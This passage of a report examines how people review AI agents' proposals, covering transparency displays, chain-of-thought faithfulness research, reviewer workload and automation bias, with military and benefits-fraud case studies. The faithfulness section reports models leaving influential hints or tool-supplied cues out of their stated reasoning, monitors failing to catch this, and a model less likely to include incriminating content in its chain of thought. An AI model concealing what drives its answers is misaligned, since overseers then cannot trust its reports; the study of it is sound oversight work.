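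| What has changed? | Differences since the reviewer last looked | A new address record arrived on Tuesday | The agent rewrote the second plan overnight |

### The elements that need most care

In both cases, the dangerous error is an inference that reads like a fact. The headquarters agent writes that the bridge is open, but someone only saw a truck cross it nine days ago. A screen that separates observations from inferences gives the reviewer a short list of things to check. Ordinary software should separate them, because a model that has mistaken an inference for a fact may well label it as a fact. The software can treat text copied from a record as an observation and everything the model wrote as an inference. Observations can be wrong too, so each should link to the original record.

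Rejected options are harder to show accurately. A model asked afterwards what else it considered can list plausible options that it never examined, so it is safer to take the rejected options from the agent's saved drafts and searches. A planner could not read all thirty-seven discarded courses of action, but could read the closest runner-up and why the agent dropped it, see how many others there were, and open any of them.

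Systems often show uncertainty as a single percentage, which is hard to interpret. Models' own estimates are a poor source for that figure. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite earlier research that found language models are often overconfident, particularly on tasks that need specialised knowledge. Richard and colleagues point out that operators need a defined baseline of a system's performance to judge how far to rely on it. For the benefits agent, a useful baseline would be how often past proposals based on the same kind of match were wrong. The agency should count errors found on appeal or in audits as well as those that caseworkers caught, because otherwise careless reviewing will make the agent look more accurate than it is.

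### The situation-awareness-based transparency model

Military researchers have a model for deciding what an agent should display. Jessie Chen and colleagues developed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, usually shortened to SAT, in 2014 at the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out three corresponding levels of information:

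- *Level 1* covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
- *Level 2* covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account.
- *Level 3* covers what it expects to happen, the likelihood of success or failure, and its uncertainty about those predictions.

The three levels of the SAT model are independent, so a designer can include or omit any of them, whereas in a person each level of situation awareness builds on the one before. For the headquarters agent, level 1 would show the fuel convoy's route. Level 2 would show that the agent chose the shortest road able to carry loaded tankers, and level 3 would show the expected arrival time and the chance of delay.

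Level 2 also lets the reviewer correct the agent. Suppose the agent avoids a good road because of a weight limit that army engineers lifted last week. The planner knows about the engineers' work but can spot the mistake only if the screen lists the weight limit among the agent's constraints.

The Pentagon paid for a test of the model in a project called IMPACT, which concerned defending a base with several kinds of unmanned vehicle. In a laboratory simulation, an agent suggested which vehicles to send and by what routes, and college students decided which of its plans to carry out. The researchers compared a display of basic plan information with one that added the agent's reasoning, and with a third that also added predictions and uncertainty. Students performed best with the fullest display, and were also best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its incorrect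 ones. They took no longer and reported no heavier workload. A replication with a slightly different interface again found the best performance with the fullest display, but the students took significantly longer to respond.

Experiments with an agent called RoboLeader showed that more information does not always help. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated environment while doing several other tasks, and RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the information behind it, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

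When participants knew little about the alternative route, seeing the agent's reason made them less complacent and improved their choices. Also showing them the age of the information removed this benefit. Participants who saw both went along with the agent about as readily as those who saw no reason, and reported trusting it more than those who saw only the reason. In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

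This result is a problem for designers who want to show the age of every source. The researchers explain it by saying that the time was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog might mean that the fog is still there or that it has probably lifted, and a busy person can't quickly tell which. A screen could instead compare the age with a limit that people set beforehand: "Last bridge report: nine days old. Your limit: 24 hours." That wording seems likely to help, but these experiments did not test it.

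The evidence on displaying uncertainty is also mixed. In another of the projects, participants monitored a robotic mule carrying an infantry squad's supplies. They understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included its predictions, but adding its level of uncertainty brought no further benefit. An earlier study by Helldin and colleagues found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, though it slowed them down and added to their workload.

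All of this is based on a small body of work. A literature review by DST Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, found only five studies that had varied the level of transparency and measured the effects. The IMPACT participants were students working in a simulation. The researchers also controlled what the agent displayed, whereas an agent built on a language model writes its own account of its reasoning, and that account may be wrong.

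### What four kinds of explanation can show

In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme, which, like the work of Chen's group, aimed to make machines easier to understand. Designers today can choose among four main kinds of explanation, each of which answers a different question.

Feature importance shows which parts of the input most affected an output, for instance by highlighting words in a document. Some methods do this by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one for inputs close to the case in question. For the benefits agent, a feature score might show that the wage report affected the output far more than the address record did. This helps a reviewer see what to check first, but it cannot show that the wage report belongs to someone else. The score also covers only what the model received, so it cannot reveal a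 record the agent never fetched. A score for one output explains little about a run of thirty steps in which the agent chose its own inputs.

Examples show the reviewer past cases similar to the present one. A caseworker who sees that three of five earlier matches on a common name were mistakes has a strong reason to telephone the recipient. But someone has to define what counts as similar, and two cases with the same recorded details can still differ in something important that the records leave out.

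The model's stated reasoning is the most readable kind of information. It can be a chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer, or an explanation written afterwards. Many commercial products show neither in full. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give users what appears to be a summary of the chain of thought. Stated reasoning can alert reviewers to considerations they would have missed, and they can check its factual claims against the records. However, it may not describe what produced the answer.

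An action log records which databases the agent searched, what it asked for, what came back and what it wrote. If the systems the agent used keep the log, the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. A log can prove that the agent never looked for a newer bridge report, but it doesn't show how much weight the model gave to anything it read. A raw log of thirty steps is also too long for anyone to read for every case.

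For an agent, the log is the best foundation because it is the only one of the four that covers the whole trajectory. The screen can show the few entries relevant to the decision and keep the rest one click away.

### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it matches what drove the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra text to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe how it got there. Or it may encode content in word choices and patterns that a human reader would not notice.

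The most common test looks for after-the-fact justification. Researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and reported 74.8% for the same model, but it used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime. These percentages therefore depend heavily on the method. Even at the higher figure, the model did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers the hint had influenced.

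Agents raise a further problem because most of what they read comes from tools rather than from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions where people's values differ, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each test included a clue to the user's preference, placed with identical wording in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. The clue either stated the preference or required the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

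When they tailored an answer to the preference, all 15 models recorded that decision in their reasoning less often if the clue came from a tool result than if it came from a user message. Across all tests with a clue, the share of answers that followed the preference without recording that decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the clue than when it was explicit.

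Gema and colleagues then asked another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to spot the tailored answers. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer helped it slightly when the clue was in the user's message, but made no detectable difference when the clue came from a tool. A weaker monitoring model benefited from the reasoning in both situations, though it was less accurate overall.

The benefits agent reads almost everything through tools. If an old note in the file calls a recipient "difficult", the note could tip a borderline recommendation without being mentioned in the stated reason. The experiment doesn't prove that this would happen, because it concerned users' preferences rather than evidence in records, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves instead of letting the models choose them. Still, the result was consistent across eight model families, and it concerns tools, the channel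 agents depend on most.

Telling a model to disclose everything that influenced it is an unreliable remedy and can make its answers less accurate. Gema and colleagues instructed models to attribute each piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap in candour between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less candid about user messages. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that explicit instructions to acknowledge hints increased acknowledgement, but the share of correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the rate at which models followed misleading hints rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Perhaps discussing a hint made it more prominent.

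Some evidence also favours stated reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted hints become less useful as a test as models get better at ignoring them. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model says one patient has heart disease and a second, who differs only in age, does not. A faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned age.

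In their experiment, other AI models tried to predict such answers with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the score is:

(A with explanation − A without) ÷ (1 − A without)

A score of 1 means that explanations make prediction perfect, and 0 means that they add nothing. For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 84%, the score is 0.2, because accuracy rose by 4 of the 20 points possible. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics. A model's own explanations were also better for predicting its behaviour than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones.

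The explanations were informative but far from complete. Between 5% and 15% were also highly misleading: every predicting model got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Hidden social bias was not the usual pattern, however. In a task about predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were most often linked to changes in education and occupation, while sex and race made no difference.

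The stated reasoning of newer models is not clearly more faithful. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning are improving in its more powerful models. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

A review screen should therefore present the stated reason as a set of claims to check. A designer can also borrow Mayne and colleagues' method of running the agent again with one piece of evidence removed. If the benefits agent still proposes suspension without the wage report, the wage report was not the reason, even if the explanation cites it. Because an agent can give different answers to the same input, the agency would need several such runs, so the method suits disputed cases and samples better than every file.

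### How explanations affect reliance

Even a faithful explanation can do harm if it persuades people to accept wrong answers. Earlier experiments repeatedly found that people made better decisions when the AI explained itself. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them think. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0% and the two together 74.6%.

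Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some of their 1,626 participants saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others saw an explanation as well. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%.

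The average was flat because explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The partial exception was the book reviews, where explaining the AI's preferred answer improved people's accuracy by 5% on the reviews the AI had got wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, so they may have learned to distrust it. If so, people resist a persuasive explanation when they can spot the error themselves.

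Confidence scores have a drawback too. Some participants used them as a rule for when to stop checking. One wrote: "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." (Marvin was the AI's name in the experiment.)

The participants were online workers doing low-stakes tasks, and the explanations were mostly highlighted words or short arguments. The main result is similar in recent experiments with language models. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did no clear harm, but they didn't help people catch errors, and people failed to override about six in ten wrong recommendations with or without them.

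Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation. They recruited five groups of 25 people who had finished high school and asked each person to judge an AI's answers to eight very hard science and mathematics problems, four of which the AI had got wrong. Participants could seldom solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
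|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation arguing that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. Their figures support this only for one-sided explanations, since people who read the chain of thought accepted wrong answers no more often than people who read no reasoning or explanation. Showing both sides was the most promising, because it raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% amounts to roughly seven judgements and could easily be chance.

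Showing both sides may also be less useful to experts. Among people who said they already knew the solution to a problem, those who saw both arguments judged correctly 61.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for those who saw only the answer. The result is weak because these subgroups were smaller still, but a caseworker is more like these people than like someone facing an impossible physics problem.

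An agency that chooses the review screen its staff prefer may end up with the one that misleads them most. In the same study, people rated the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, more than any other, although it led them to accept the most wrong answers. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people coped best with the AI's mistakes under the conditions they liked and trusted least. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which people took GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

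*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the AI and its reliability. When a caseworker can open the records and call the recipient, the experiments give more reason to help them weigh that evidence than to improve the AI's explanations.

### A review screen before and after redesign

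Both versions of this screen are invented. A caseworker is reviewing the file of Anna Martin, who receives $640 a month. The benefits agent has found wages that belong to a different Anna Martin with the same date of birth.

In the original version, a red label at the top reads "Ineligible: 94% confidence". Below it are three fluent sentences stating that Ms Martin works full-time at a warehouse, that her wages exceed the programme's limit and that suspension is therefore appropriate. A large green button approves the suspension. A small grey link returns the case, but the caseworker must first write a justification. Another link opens the agent's complete forty-page log.

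This screen gives the caseworker almost no chance of finding the error. It presents the match between two records as a fact about Ms Martin and gives no date for the wages. Nobody could say what the 94% measures. The explanation gives reasons for only one side, and disagreeing takes ten times as long as agreeing.

The redesigned version has no verdict at the top. It begins with the proposed action: stop Ms Martin's payment from 1 December and send her the letter the same day. Next comes a column of observations, which ordinary software fills by copying from the records:

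- An employer reported wages for an Anna Martin with this date of birth, covering July to September. The report arrived on 4 November and contains no Social Security number.
- Ms Martin confirmed her address in August. It is 200 miles from the warehouse.

Two inferences appear beside the observations, under the heading "What the agent inferred". The first is that both records describe the same person, and the second is that she still has the job. Each is shown with the evidence for it. The missing number casts doubt on the match, and the dates show that the job could have ended before the report arrived. Mismatched records and outdated job information are this agent's two common errors.

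After the records, the caseworker sees the strongest argument for suspension and the strongest against it, in one sentence each. This order lets someone who knows the work form a view before reading the arguments. In place of the 94%, the screen shows that, of the last 150 proposals based only on a name and date of birth, caseworkers, auditors or appeals found 22 to be wrong. A short list from the log shows what the agent did not do, including contacting the employer. Another line gives the likely effect of a mistake, with Ms Martin losing the payment on the day her rent is due and waiting about three weeks to get it back. If the caseworker has opened the file before, the screen highlights anything new since then.

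Three buttons of equal size at the bottom let the reviewer suspend the payment, continue it, or ask the employer for a Social Security number. None requires more typing than the others. In this case, asking the employer is the sensible choice, and the payment continues until the employer replies.

The agent writes only the inferences and the two arguments, so an unfaithful explanation can do less damage than before. But the agent might still write a weak argument against its own proposal or fail to find the address record. The agency can reduce the second risk by having ordinary software fetch a fixed set of records for every case, regardless of what the agent read.

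The new screen also takes longer to read, perhaps several minutes rather than seconds. The agency can shorten it for easy cases, such as a death record that matches on Social Security number. It should decide which cases are easy based on the kind of evidence involved, never on the agent's confidence.

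## Giving reviewers enough time, attention and independence

The redesigned screen for Anna Martin's case takes several minutes to read, so the agency has to set aside staff time for it. A programme can work out whether it has enough staff time before it buys anything.

### When approval becomes a formality

Suppose the benefits agent proposes 400 suspensions a day. The agency has three reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviewing after meetings and breaks. Together they have 3 × 6 × 60 = 1,080 minutes, or 2.7 minutes for each proposal. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer must open the records and sometimes telephone an employer, the team can check 90 proposals a day, leaving 310 unchecked.

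Checking all 400 properly would take 4,800 minutes and require 14 reviewers. An agency that can't hire eleven more people could have the agent submit fewer proposals, or set a shorter check for cases that rest on strong evidence. If it kept three reviewers and 400 proposals, it could accurately report that a person approved every suspension, even though nobody had checked most of the recipients' cases.

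The daily average also understates the pressure on reviewers, because work arrives in bursts. The benefits agent works at night, so all 400 proposals are waiting when the office opens, and the long queue gives reviewers a reason to hurry. A military staff may have little to review for a week and then receive a dozen revised plans in the first hour of a crisis, when its planners have the least time.

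### How many agents one person can supervise

Someone who watches several agents at once needs a different calculation. Researchers who study teams of robots, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. If an agent can run for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, one person can supervise six agents, because five can work while the person attends to the sixth.

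Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell later included the time an agent spends waiting for its supervisor. If a supervisor takes another four minutes to notice that an agent needs help and remember what it was doing, the calculation becomes 20 ÷ 8 + 1 = 3.5, so the supervisor can handle three agents, half as many as before.

Neglect time is hardest to know for AI agents because their failures can be hard to see. A supervisor can see that a robot is stuck against a wall, but a supply subagent with an outdated bridge report keeps producing fluent plans. The supervision difficulties that Richard and colleagues describe would shorten neglect time and lengthen interaction time, so the formula is best used to set an upper limit. An agent that starts four subagents may also take up more of the supervisor's capacity than a single agent would.

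### What an imperfect reviewer can catch

Even with enough time, reviewers approve some wrong proposals and refuse some right ones. Suppose 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but refuses 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the reviewer stops 12 of the 20 wrong ones, lets the other 8 through, and refuses 49 of the 980 right ones. The table compares this with having no reviewer, and with having two reviewers who make their mistakes independently.

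| Arrangement, per 1,000 proposals | Wrong proposals approved | Right proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 8 | 49 |
| Two reviewers, either can refuse | 3 | 96 |
| Two reviewers, both must refuse | 13 | 2 |

One reviewer prevents 12 wrongful suspensions, more than half of them, but adds 49 wrongful refusals, so the total number of mistakes rises from 20 to 57. The review is still worthwhile if a wrongful suspension does at least about four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal (49 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.1). This is probably true in the benefits case, because a wrongful suspension may cause someone to lose their home, while a wrongful refusal costs the agency some payments until the next check.

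Only 12 of this reviewer's 61 refusals are correct. A supervisor who looks only at refusals will see someone who is wrong four times out of five and may tell them to refuse less often, even though the reviewer is doing what the agency needs.

Review is harder to justify as the agent improves. If only 0.2% of proposals are wrong, the same reviewer prevents about one wrongful suspension per 1,000 proposals and still refuses about 50 correct ones. The review then does more good than harm only if a wrongful suspension is more than 40 times as harmful as refusing a correct proposal. This assumes that the reviewer still catches 60% of errors when errors are rare, but the evidence suggests that the share falls.

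### Why attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to miss what it leaves out, when other evidence should prompt doubt. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

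The broadest evidence on how automation affects the people who work with it is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues, which combined 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. With more automation, people did better in routine conditions and had less work, but they did worse when the automation failed, and their situation awareness tended to decline. The harm was most likely where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Both hypothetical agents go beyond analysing information, since one recommends suspensions and the other drafts plans. The experiments predate AI agents and mostly used simulations, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

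A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has checked 200 correct proposals has learned to see checking as a waste of time.

People who know a little about AI may use its advice less well than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an aircraft identification task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, with help from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias, or relying too much on the aid, appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make staff who were too suspicious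 of AI trust it too much. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, although Horowitz and Kahn argue that relatively junior personnel do this kind of task in real life.

Military training may help. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same experiment to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 demographically similar members of the public from the earlier study. Participants first identified a target themselves, then saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the quality of the advice. But they were volunteers from one course, the survey took a median of 12 minutes, and they were not in combat. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The result is encouraging about new officers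 but provides little evidence about more senior officers who are tired after days of operations.

The most relevant evidence on agents is Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, in which the testers' detection rate fell sharply after 50 requests. A benefits reviewer who spent 2.7 minutes on each proposal would reach the fiftieth in a little over two hours. If caseworkers did no better than the testers' overall detection rate of 13.6%, they would stop fewer than three of the 20 wrongful suspensions in the example.

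### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, after the software classified the aircraft as a missile of the kind that homes in on radar. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the software classified it as a ballistic missile.

The British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile were too broad, that the crew's training was inadequate and that the battery lacked communications that would have given it a wider picture. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry inferred that a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment was the most likely reason it did not answer the battery's signals. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported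 that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software.

*Army of None*, by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes how small the human role had become by the second shootdown. An officer who wanted to prepare for a possible attack ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic firing mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire, but the people involved thought they still had a decision to make.

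Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and the organisation used the automated settings by default. Operator inattention should not take all the blame. The operators had a minute to decide, a misleading label and no independent source of information. The army had also prepared them for heavy missile attacks, in which hesitating would have been dangerous.

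### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's case is closer to the hypothetical benefits agent, although the software followed fixed rules and was not an agent. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent claims. When a claim did not match an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. It could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefit, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

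The agency later reviewed its own decisions. MiDAS had found fraud with no human involvement in 22,427 cases, and 93% of those findings were wrong. Where staff had some involvement, about 44% were wrong. A wrong finding means that the claimant had not committed fraud, though some of these claimants may still have been overpaid by mistake.

The error rate was half as high in cases that involved staff, but human review may not be the reason. The state did not assign cases to the two groups at random, and those that reached staff may have differed from the start. Even with a person involved, more than four in ten cases ended in a wrong accusation. Staff worked from the same mismatched records and under the same presumptions, so their review was another look at the same evidence.

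Responsibility was hard to settle. Claimants sued the state and the contractors that had built the system, and the contractors disputed their part in it. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. By then, some of the people the state had wrongly accused had waited most of a decade.

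### Maven and the pace of targeting in Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, is the largest public example of AI-assisted targeting. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a target, and generated courses of action.

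Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks, and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These must be different measurements, but the statement doesn't define where either one starts or ends. If the "seconds" cover everything from finding a target to deciding to strike it, nobody can have examined the evidence in between. If they cover only the software's own step, the figure doesn't show how long people had.

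Other accounts also describe a great increase in volume. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, estimates that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 with them (GZERO Media, 2026). She adds that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Kahn and colleagues recount that before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Although much of the larger cell's work was drudgery worth eliminating, each person in it might have noticed a mistake.

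There is little evidence on whether the faster process is also accurate. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The models have changed since then, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of the system used in Iran.

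Fast strikes don't by themselves prove that nobody checked the targets. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested targets in Gaza, were probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. They attribute its use instead to the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept. Analysts had also prepared many fixed targets in Iran years before the war. The relevant measures are the total time that qualified people spent on each target and how recently they spent it, and the Pentagon has published neither.

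### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 150 to 175. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission described the school as clearly identifiable and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission is made up of independent experts, and its finding is not a court verdict.

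The American side has confirmed much less in public. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) described an internal finding that a US missile had hit the school because of a "targeting error". Lawmakers demanded the full findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 23 October. Most of what is known about AI's part therefore comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists.

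Those officials largely agree about the underlying mistake. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the US target database still listed the site as military. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images had shown separating walls, a playground and sports markings for years. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Targeting doctrine also includes vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did this for the site.

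Accounts of the software's role differ. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted sources who blamed the analysts who had built the target list over decades. It argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, since even an internet search turned up the school. In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of that report, Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

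The two accounts can be reconciled. People made the wrong entry and failed to correct it. The software then included the entry in a list of recommendations, and staff may have assumed from this that a person or a system had checked it. In the newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, Erfan (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that some personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The newsletter is partisan, and its headline claims more than the reporting it summarises. If this detail is right, Minab was an error of omission, in which people relied on the system for a warning it did not give. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

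Erfan, again citing Bloomberg, writes that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In six hours, one person could spend about 22 seconds on each of 1,000 targets, while ten people dividing the list could spend 3.6 minutes on each. The calculation is crude, because such a team would work through a prepared list over weeks and concentrate on the doubtful sites. Even so, one person could not have examined a list that long with any care.

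American forces made comparable mistakes before they had such software. Crootof (2026), writing in Lawfare, compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. This weakens any claim that AI was a necessary cause, but a faster process may still have removed a chance to catch the error.

After the strike, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), and Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. This is sensible, because software can compare every entry with current maps. But staff reportedly believed that Maven already did something similar, and the new function will give them more reason to assume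 that someone else has checked. The command should tell reviewers which databases the function covers and what it cannot find.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

*Fewer and better-chosen gates.* Agencies should first reduce the number of decisions that people must review and choose them more carefully, because every other remedy takes up reviewers' time and only this one frees it. The case for this is mostly arithmetic, supported by the findings on attention over long sessions. In the benefits office, ordinary software might use rules written by officials to clear 250 proposals that rest on strong evidence, leaving 150 for people. At 12 minutes each, those still need five reviewers. The agency should also check a random sample of the cleared cases, since the rules may be wrong. Software cannot clear cases that a person must decide for legal or moral reasons, so if there are too many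 of these, the agent has to propose fewer.

Reviewers who form their own view before seeing the AI's advice have something to compare it with. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations. Kahn and colleagues also asked for people's judgements first, in their case to see who changed their minds. An agency that records reviewers' answers before and after they see the advice can track this in every case, including how often reviewers abandon a correct judgement. The method is less useful where the agent also chose the evidence, because the reviewer's first judgement then depends on the agent's selection.

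*Planted errors.* People often miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory version of baggage screening by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the effect hard to eliminate, but short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback reduced it. Airport X-ray machines already insert fictional weapons into images of real bags. The benefits agency could add invented files with known faults and tell the reviewer straight after each one whether they had caught the fault. Twenty such files a day would take four of the team's 18 hours, and engineers would have to make sure that approving one could not stop a real payment. No comparable result exists yet for reviewers of government AI agents, and a case file is very different from an X-ray image. Planted errors can also be used in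 testing to measure how well reviewers perform.

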